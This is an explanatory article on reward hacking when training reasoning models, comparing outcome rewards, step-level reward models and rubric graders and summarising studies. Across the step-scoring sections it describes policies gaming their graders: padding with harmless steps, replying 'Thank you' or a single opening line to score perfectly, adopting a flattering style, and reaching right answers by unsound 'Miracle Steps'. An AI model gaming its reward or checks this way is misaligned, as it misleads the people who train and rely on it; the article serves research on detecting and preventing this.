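# Grading whole reasoning trajectories against rubrics as a defence against reward hacking

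## Three ways to reward a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train it to do this well partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored highly. In mathematics, the score usually depends only on the final answer. This score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a model can get a high score with working that makes no sense.

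One proposed remedy is to have a second language model grade the whole solution against a rubric, a list of criteria usually specific to that problem. A logical flaw should then reduce the first model's reward even when its answer is right. But the grader is also a language model, and it can be fooled.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Everything it writes in one attempt at a problem, from the first step to the final answer, is a trajectory. In each round of training, the policy writes several trajectories for the same problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A reward function gives each trajectory a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring trajectories more probable and the others less probable. The next round uses new problems.

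Training doesn't require showing the policy a correct solution. The policy learns almost entirely from its reward scores, so it matters a great deal what those scores measure.

Many of the studies in this field use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO judges each trajectory against the others in its group. If a group has $G$ trajectories with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

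$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so if a trajectory does well overall, training reinforces its bad lines along with its good ones.

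The formula compares each trajectory only with others in its group, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. Dividing by the spread of rewards also enlarges the advantages on problems where nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail, since the spread there is small. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some researchers drop the divisor for that reason, but that doing so also weakens the training signal from a hard problem that only one attempt in many gets right.

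Some of the studies use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm from 2017. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in the text, and compares the trajectory's reward with that prediction. GRPO saves the memory and computation that the second network needs by using the group's average reward instead, which *DeepSeekMath* calculated from 64 trajectories per question. Both algorithms limit how far a single update can move the policy, and both usually penalise it for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

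The reward function is a separate part of the training setup, so researchers can replace it without changing anything else. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with PPO in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained two copies of a small model with the same settings, rewarding one based on its final answers and the other based on rubric scores.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

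A developer training a model to do mathematics wants something like valid reasoning that ends in a true answer. No program can measure that directly, so the developer computes something simpler, called a proxy reward, and trains on it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^\star$ for the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy, and call the difference $r^\star - \tilde{r}$ the proxy gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) spells out the premise behind training on a proxy, which is that increasing a good proxy should also increase the true reward.

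Reward hacking happens when the premise fails and the measured reward rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account of reward hacking, with a cleaning robot as its example. The owner of a house values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and has a true value of 2. The paper calls a pair of rewards hackable if they rank any two behaviours in opposite orders, as they do here. If the owner instead rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two behaviours are ranked in opposite orders, so an incomplete reward can be safe, though this takes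 some luck or care.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy may behave in any way, including at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. The theorem shows that some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, but not that training will find such a change. The paper also calls its definitions conservative. Training does sometimes find one, though. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five. Typically, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward drops while the proxy keeps rising.

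*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. The trained policy counts as hacking if it ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. By that standard, a model that learns to guess some answers while also solving more problems properly has not hacked its reward. Work on mathematical reasoning mostly uses the looser definition. Mang and colleagues call it reward hacking when a model collects reward for right answers that its reasoning does not support, whether or not the model has improved in other respects. The looser definition is more useful here, but a finding of "reward hacking" in this literature need not mean that training made the model worse.

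### One flawed solution under three rewards

Mang and colleagues print a solution that shows especially clearly how the rewards differ. In the problem, a process P reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications of P, the point is at S₆ = (−7, −1). The task is to find its starting position, S₀.

Reflecting in the y-axis, moving down 2, and then reflecting in the x-axis undoes P once, because these are the opposite moves in reverse order. Doing this six times takes S₆ back to S₀.

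The solution came from the model that Mang and colleagues trained on final answers. It makes the right three moves in the right order but counts each one as a full reversal of P. It reflects (−7, −1) in the y-axis and labels the result, (7, −1), as S₅. It then moves down 2 to (7, −3), which it labels S₄, and reflects in the x-axis to get (7, 3), which it labels S₃. Three more moves lead through (−7, 3) and (−7, 1) to (−7, −1), which it labels S₀. Six moves reverse P only twice, so that point is actually S₄.

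Yet (−7, −1) is the correct answer. P sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and a second application sends it back to (x, y). The point therefore alternates between two positions, and S₀, S₂, S₄ and S₆ are all the same. This appears nowhere in the solution. If the problem had given (−7, −1) as the position after five applications, the same method would have stopped after five moves, at (−7, 1), when the right answer is (7, 3).

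Researchers call a solution like this, with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning, a false positive. They have sorted false positives into several kinds, including lucky coincidence.

**Outcome reward.** An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A program compares the answer with the answer key and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The flawed solution gets full marks because its answer, (−7, −1), matches the key.

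Mang and colleagues also include an attempt at the same problem by their rubric-trained model. The model works out the formula for P, shows that applying P twice changes nothing, and concludes that S₀ must equal S₆. In a final check, it mistakenly writes (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), but this doesn't affect the argument. This attempt also gets 1. An outcome reward can't distinguish the two attempts because it ignores the steps, and Wang and colleagues attribute the proxy gap of answer-only training to this.

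(A point of vocabulary: an "outcome reward model" is sometimes something else, a trained network that predicts at each token whether the answer will turn out correct. Lambert notes that the literature uses the term in several ways.)

A **step-level reward model**, usually called a process reward model (PRM) in papers, scores each reasoning step in turn, given the problem and the steps before it. Traditionally, it is trained on examples with a label on every step, and it marks each step as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1).

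It is unclear how such a model should grade the point-reflection solution. The geometry is correct in every line, but the labels are wrong. Reflecting (−7, −1) in the y-axis does give (7, −1), for example, but a single reflection does not yield S₅. A model that checks only the moves would pass all six lines, while one that checks the labels should mark the first line wrong. Checking each stated position against the true one gives a third result. S₅, S₄, S₂ and S₁ are false, but S₃ and S₀ happen to be true, so the solution would seem to recover twice from an error that is never corrected.

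How the labels were made also matters. People can write them, or a program can have a model continue from a given step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. The second method might well score this solution too generously, because a model that continues from its false lines in the same way reaches the correct point. The trainer then has to combine the step scores, and how it does so affects how easily a policy can exploit them.

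**Rubric grader.** Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to turn a private sense of quality into stated standards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model writes. The grader is a language model that takes in the problem, the rubric and the entire trajectory, and applies the rubric to give the whole trajectory a score. Mang and colleagues' grader, the Rubric Reward Model, first writes an analysis and then awards a whole number of points from 0 to 10, which typically becomes a reward between 0 and 1.

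An invented rubric for the point-reflection problem gives 3 points for reversing P correctly, 5 for accounting for all six applications (by carrying them out or by proving that P repeats), and 2 for a conclusion that follows from the work. The flawed solution earns only the first 3 points. Its error is a miscount, which the second criterion covers, so the grader does not need to decide which line is at fault. The sound solution might earn 9, losing a point for the slip in its check.

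We can use the GRPO formula to calculate how this affects training when the two solutions are in a group with two others that have wrong answers and score 2 points each on the rubric.

| Trajectory | Outcome reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted, right answer | 1 | +1.00 | 0.3 | −0.34 |
| Sound, right answer | 1 | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.71 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −0.69 |
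| Wrong answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0.2 | −0.69 |

Training with the outcome reward reinforces the miscounted solution exactly as strongly as the sound one, while training with the rubric pushes the policy away from the miscount. The rubric's effect depends on the other scores in the group, however. If the other three trajectories had all scored 0, the miscounted solution's 0.3 would have been the best score, with an advantage of +1.73, and training would have reinforced it. A low rubric score discourages a bad solution only when the policy can sometimes produce a better one.

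A rubric score is still a proxy. It depends on whether the criteria cover the flaw and whether the grader applies them properly. A careless grader might give the 5 points to a solution that miscounts and then adds a confident sentence about having reversed all six applications. The rewards differ in how much of the trajectory can affect the score, and therefore in how much of it the policy can use to raise the score dishonestly.

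| Reward | What is scored | What information is needed | What is paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | The final answer | The correct answer | A right answer, by any route |
| Step-level reward model | Each step in turn | A model trained on step labels | Steps that the model rates as sound |
| Rubric grader | The whole trajectory | A rubric for the problem and a language model to apply it | A solution that the grader judges to meet the criteria |

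## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

An outcome reward credits a correct answer regardless of the reasoning that produced it. How much this matters depends on how often that reasoning is unsound, and on whether training makes unsound reasoning more common. Yuan, Mang and colleagues, who built the Rubric Reward Model, investigated this by reading several hundred solutions from one small model, and other researchers have since examined much stronger models. Their estimates of how many correct answers rest on unsound reasoning range from about 1% to all of them, largely because they define unsound reasoning differently.

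### Six kinds of false positive

Yuan and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on final answers alone. The model then made four attempts at each of 170 problems, producing 680 solutions. The problems included 30 from AIME2024 and 40 from AMC2023 (both American school competitions), 50 from MATH500 and 50 from OlympiadBench.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro first reported any errors in the solutions, explained how flawed solutions could still reach the right answer, and condensed its reports into a draft list of types. Four annotators, all PhD students with training in advanced mathematics, then decided which solutions were false positives and gave each one a type from the list, or "other" with an explanation. They discarded five problems, one because it needed a missing diagram and the rest because the problem was too hard for them or they weren't sure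 they understood the solution. The final classification has six types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
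| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model tests a few cases and asserts a general rule, which happens to be true | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and declares it always even | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | A correct result appears that nothing before it justifies | Solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73, which is right | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model adds an unproved assumption that happens to hold | Assumes that the triangle of greatest area is equilateral, as it is in this problem | 18 |
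| Outcome irrelevance | The model makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These counts add up to 131. In a separate tabulation of the human verdicts, 152 of the model's 403 correct answers (38%) were reached by unsound reasoning. The share varies widely with the problems. If we pool these verdicts with those on the rubric-trained copy of the model, the share is 14% on MATH500 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

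These types of error are not equally serious. A solution that divides by x without ruling out zero is missing a line, but the rest may be fine. An irrelevant error can occur in a sound argument, as in the final check of the point-reflection solution. A solution that relies on a Miracle Step, however, has no argument to repair. The 38% includes everything a strict marker would object to, while Miracle Steps appear in only about one in twenty correct answers.

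One solution can combine several types. Yuan and colleagues print an attempt at a problem that asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, satisfying

$$f^{g(n)+1}(n) + g^{f(n)}(n) + g(n+1) = f(n+1) + 1$$

where a superscript means applying the function that many times. The only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tries two other simple pairs, which both fail at n = 1. It then produces the correct pair with nothing leading up to it (a Miracle Step), checks it at n = 1 only, and declares it a solution (inductive overgeneralisation).

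The model then tries to show that there are no other solutions. It mistakenly takes f(f(n)) to be n² instead of n, gets n² + 1 = n + 1, notes that this isn't true for all n, and concludes that its pair is the only solution. The annotation labels this mistake as outcome irrelevance, but if the step were correct, the model's own answer would be wrong.

### Where Miracle Steps come from

To find out how a model can give a correct answer that its working doesn't support, Yuan and colleagues had the model give a final answer with no working. They used beam search, which extends many partial outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable, to collect its 64 most likely answers to each problem.

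The correct answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of false positive. For many problems, then, the model can produce the correct answer before it has written any reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues think memorisation probably contributes. The model may have seen the problem and its answer during pretraining, when it learns from a large body of text, and may remember the answer but not the derivation. They consider three other explanations, and I don't think their evidence rules out any of them.

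The problems might be easy. Yuan and colleagues reply that many are competition problems, which the model solves less than 20% of the time in a single attempt, even when it writes out its working. But that average is weak evidence of how hard the problems behind the false positives are, since the model answered each of those correctly at least once.

The model might also be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be expressions, intervals or functions, and the model did about as well there. This counts against blind guessing, but some answers can still be easy to guess. The paper's sample of OlympiadBench answers includes 2 and f(x) = 1/x. In the functional equation above, the "miraculous" pair was the third simple pair the model tried, and trial and error explains it at least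 as well as memory does.

Finally, the model might use features of the problem to estimate the answer roughly. Yuan and colleagues print some of the 64 candidates for three AIME problems. The candidates for a problem whose answer is 809 include 1012, 675 and 1350, but also 807, 808 and 810. Most of those for a problem whose answer is 540 are round numbers such as 600, 900 and 1200. Yuan and colleagues think these lists reflect knowledge of the problem rather than naive guessing. That seems right, but a model can know roughly what an answer should look like without having memorised it. A memorised answer should be much more probable than nearby numbers, and a test that accepts any of 64 candidates can't show whether it is.

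The gap between 83% and 63% doesn't establish that memorisation causes Miracle Steps either. In a Miracle Step, by definition, the model reaches the answer without the working, so any shortcut, whether remembering the answer or estimating it, would produce a similar gap. The numbers are also small. If the comparison rests on the 21 annotated cases, about four fewer hits would erase the gap. Yuan and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational. A better test would use problems written after the model's pretraining data was collected, since the model couldn't have memorised their answers.

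Some newer models recall answers openly. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a model that gets stuck on the tension analysis in a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model writes that it will "recall known fact", names a parabola and adds "I've seen this". It then supplies a two-line justification for its answer, which is correct.

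### How often stronger models do it

Yuan and colleagues also collected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each problem once to four leading models of September 2025, and human annotators graded the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Of these, unsound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 (14%) |
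| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These problems are designed to invite unsound solutions, so the rates don't apply to ordinary problems. GPT-5's rate is based on only 29 answers, so its true rate on such problems could be from about 5% to 30%. The marking was also strict. One problem states that the points D, E, C and F are collinear, and the annotators faulted all four models for not considering other orders along the line, though many readers would take the listed order as given. The annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether o4-mini's reasoning was sound, because it tends to leave out steps.

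Earlier models did far worse on harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Mahdavi and colleagues, who checked solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was right 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0.

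Small models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, even on easier tasks. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The paper counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on an automatic measure, so these percentages depend on the cut-off.

The two most informative studies of recent frontier models seem at first to contradict each other. In one, Ren and colleagues examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, some from competitions and others from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. A solution counts as a "solution hack" if it reaches the right answer but replaces the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search. Solution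 hacks made up 8.2% of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from the same exam. They labelled the first false step in each solution, combining the judgements of physicists with a debate between language models. Of the 154 correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't change the answer. The remaining two, about 1% of the correct answers, lacked a valid argument. One of these answered a question about whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model correctly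 answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity.

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different subjects. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used shortcuts to reach about 21% of their correct answers in mathematics but only 5% in physics.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define unsound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues marked a step as wrong only if it was false, and accepted plausible claims without proof. By that rule, neither a Miracle Step to a true result nor an untested assumption that happens to hold is an error. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, count as unsound some solutions whose answers are beyond doubt. In one, the model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers,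 and multiplies runs of primes until one matches. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the match proves the answer, even though the model has avoided the intended number theory.

Neither set of labels is very reliable. Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models and compared its labels with those of experts on 300 solutions. The panel missed 40 of 103 expert-confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. This is reasonable when shortcuts are common, but if a model rarely takes them, false alarms could outnumber misses. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the physicists and the language models agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

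Given the physics result, a grader that deducted points for every false step in these models' correct solutions would mostly penalize harmless slips. Missing arguments are more worrying, and a search for false statements can easily overlook them.

Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning are more common on harder problems, in both mathematics and science. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models do not always improve on older ones. On a fixed set of hard problems, the rate fell from 50% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35% with Opus 4.8.

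### Why outcome rewards reinforce shortcuts

An outcome reward gives the same score to sound and lucky solutions, so training reinforces each kind roughly in proportion to how often the policy produces it. Most correct attempts at an easy problem are sound, and they get most of the reinforcement. On a hard problem, the policy may produce no sound solutions, in which case all the reinforcement goes to lucky ones.

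GRPO can amplify the reinforcement of unsound reasoning that reaches a correct answer. If four attempts in a group of eight are right, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65. A lucky answer to a hard problem is therefore reinforced more than twice as strongly as a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time.

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) separates the two sources of reward. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on answers that a program can check.) In simplified form,

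$$P(\text{reward}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{unsound})\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{unsound})$$

Training can increase the number of correct answers through either sound or unsound reasoning. Unsound reasoning reaches the correct answer most often when there are few possible answers. With four options, a blind guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, and implausible wrong options make guessing easier because the model can eliminate them without solving the problem.

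Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a more general theory. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward so well during training that sound reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. They conclude that training then favours the shortcut and that more data of the same kind doesn't help. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the theory's value depends on how often real training data satisfy them.

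Their experiment is more informative. They rewrote 472 problems so that a familiar rule no longer applied, for example by requiring addition to be done before multiplication. Three models trained on outcomes lost 24 to 36 percentage points of accuracy, often restating the new rule and then calculating by the old one. Versions trained with step-level rewards lost only 8 to 11 points. Outcome training didn't create this shortcut, which is a habit from pretraining, but it did much less than step-level training to remove it.

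In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tracked small models during training, focusing on problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model learned to solve some of these. On others, which the researchers call unlearnable, it occasionally answered correctly and was rewarded, but its success rate was still below 10% at the end of training.

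One of their examples is a problem about finding the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead describes a square with two corners that have negative coordinates and so lie outside the region. It miscalculates the square's area as 256, then multiplies by 1/8 without explanation to get 32.

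Chen, He and Zhao had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning behind correct answers at several points in training. The reasoning improved substantially on the learnable problems but stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that outcome training often made reasoning easier to verify, but not reliably, and did not ensure that the answer depended on the reasoning.

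These results complicate the claim that outcome rewards teach models to cheat. Training on answers often improves a policy's reasoning if the policy can find sound solutions, but otherwise it keeps rewarding bad reasoning, sometimes without even making the right answer more frequent.

The effect of removing the shortcuts also varies. Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline problems. Under the strictest wording, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly had no sound solution to offer instead. On competition mathematics, however, a different wording raised the share of correct, shortcut-free answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could have solved properly.

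A single lucky answer is only a measurement error in the reward. Yeadon and colleagues note that such answers resemble reward hacking, since an acceptable output hides a faulty process, but they describe their own cases as ordinary mistakes. The term fits better when training increases the reward through such answers. Yuan and colleagues' counts can't show on their own that this happened, because they describe the model after training, with no matching count from before.

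A footnote in Chen, He and Zhao's paper gives the clearest sign of this. When they trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems shot up, while performance on the separate validation problems fell.

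## Scoring each step separately and how that is exploited

Outcome rewards can continue to reinforce unsound reasoning, so researchers have tried rewarding sound steps instead. This sometimes works. In the experiment with altered arithmetic rules, the policy retained much less of its old habit under step-level rewards than under outcome rewards. But the model that scores the steps also makes mistakes, and policies have learned to exploit them, in one case after about 30 updates.

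### What a step score measures

A step-level reward model gives step $i$ of a solution a score

$$r_i = \text{PRM}(q, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

where $q$ is the question and $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the steps so far. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with a small network that outputs a number at the end of each step. Because such a model reads from left to right, it scores a step without knowing what comes next, or whether anything does. Other step-level models are generative, which means that they write out a judgement of each step in words.

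Some step-scoring models estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. A mistake that the policy usually corrects later should score low on the first measure and high on the second.

The first step labels came from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers then compared ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems, measuring how often its final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step.

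| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on step marks | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two methods produced about the same number of right answers, but rewarding only the answer seems to have led to more of them being reached through bad reasoning. The raters often disagreed, so the figures in the last column are rough. More surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers did as well as one trained on human step marks. The answer-trained model's step scores agreed more closely with the human marks than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In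 a short word problem, a wrong step probably leads to a wrong answer more often than in competition mathematics.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) expanded the human marking to about 800,000 step labels on solutions to 12,000 problems. Researchers still use this dataset, PRM800K. The paper's reward model was better at picking the best of many finished solutions than either majority voting or a model that judges only outcomes. But this puts less pressure on a reward model than training does, because the policy never learns from the scores. Training with step-level rewards proved harder, and DeepSeek's researchers listed them among their unsuccessful attempts when they developed R1, according to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025).

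Human labels are expensive. One common substitute is to have a model continue from the step repeatedly and count how often it reaches the right answer, which requires an answer key and a lot of computation.

The other substitute is to have a stronger model judge each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the checker the correct answer also produced a better reward model than a single unaided check, but voting produced one that was slightly better at locating errors. Rahman and colleagues found that a checker shown the answer accepted flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and rejected sound steps in solutions with the wrong one.

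### Turning step scores into one number

Common ways to combine step scores are to take the last score, the lowest, the sum or the average. The last score makes sense when the scores estimate the chance of eventual success, since it reflects all the earlier steps, and the lowest makes sense when they mark errors, since one error can ruin a solution. Rubric methods that attach criteria to individual steps also need such a rule.

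Suppose a reward model gives the four steps of a sound solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and those of a wrong solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. Every rule ranks the sound solution first. Now suppose the policy changes the wrong solution, either by adding twelve harmless steps that score 0.9 each or by stopping after the first step.

| Solution | Last | Lowest | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
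| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with twelve harmless steps added | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 0.81 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Padding scores higher than the sound solution under every rule except taking the lowest step score, and stopping early scores higher under every rule except summing the scores. Multiplying the scores, as some researchers do, rewards stopping early just as taking the lowest does. A better reward model would give low scores to the padding and the abandoned solution, so how much a policy can gain depends on the reward model as well as the rule.

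The effect of padding on an average is easy to calculate. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and the policy adds $m$ steps with average score $\bar u$, the overall average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Adding steps can never raise the lowest score. Shihab and Afrin (2026) derived both results in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* and tested them on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open step-level model. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one, and searched for further edits that would raise the score above the original's.

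When the step scores were averaged, the search found such an edit for 17% of 107 problems, with a largest gain of 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the lowest step score was used instead, the search found only one successful edit. In a control experiment, padding accounted for every success, and corrupting the solution without padding it never worked. The lowest score was less secure on harder problems, where 19 edits raised it, though by no more than 0.02. An edit can raise the lowest score by rewriting the step that received it.

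### What happens when a policy trains on the scores

Reinforcement learning can also credit each step separately. Under the standard method, the credit for step $t$ is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. (A discount factor can shrink the later rewards.)

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$$

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a solution with three steps of thinking about the question followed by a faulty calculation. The thinking steps score well, so training makes them more likely and the faulty calculation less likely. A policy can then increase its reward by thinking about the problem without ever solving it. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of step scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

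They then replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. The policy's average score rose to 49.3, similar to the 48.3 from outcome rewards, and training needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

At update 270, however, the step-level reward shot up while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Such replies contain no mathematical error, and the reward model could not detect that the solution was missing. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the step-level model alone.

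In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that two reward models led the same policy to opposite kinds of bad solution. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems, with step-level scores as its only reward. One reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to detect the first error, so they used its lowest score for any step.

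Their abstract reports a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With the Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, and the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

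The low accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because AIME problems are so hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it might have scored close to zero under any reward. The stronger evidence is that the reward rose so much while accuracy barely improved, and that the policy in the Qwen run stopped attempting the problems.

Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics and scored them again. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

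The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since a solution's content can raise its reward-model score and still be wrong. The 43% is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rewording alone lowers the score. In a separate test with a larger Skywork model, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, so most of the drop probably reflects a learned style.

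Other tests in the paper suggest that these models mainly check whether each step looks right in its immediate context. When the researchers deleted the question, the solutions' average score fell by only 0.07 with the Qwen model and 0.20 with the larger Skywork model. They also used the reward models' gradients to search for token strings that inflate the scores of flawed solutions. This worked well against the smaller Skywork model but not against the Qwen model. Evidently, a model that resists this kind of search won't necessarily resist reinforcement learning.

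Generative reward models can also be exploited. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO against a 14-billion-parameter model that judges each step and then the whole solution. They tried several reward formulas, and the policy learned a different exploit for each.

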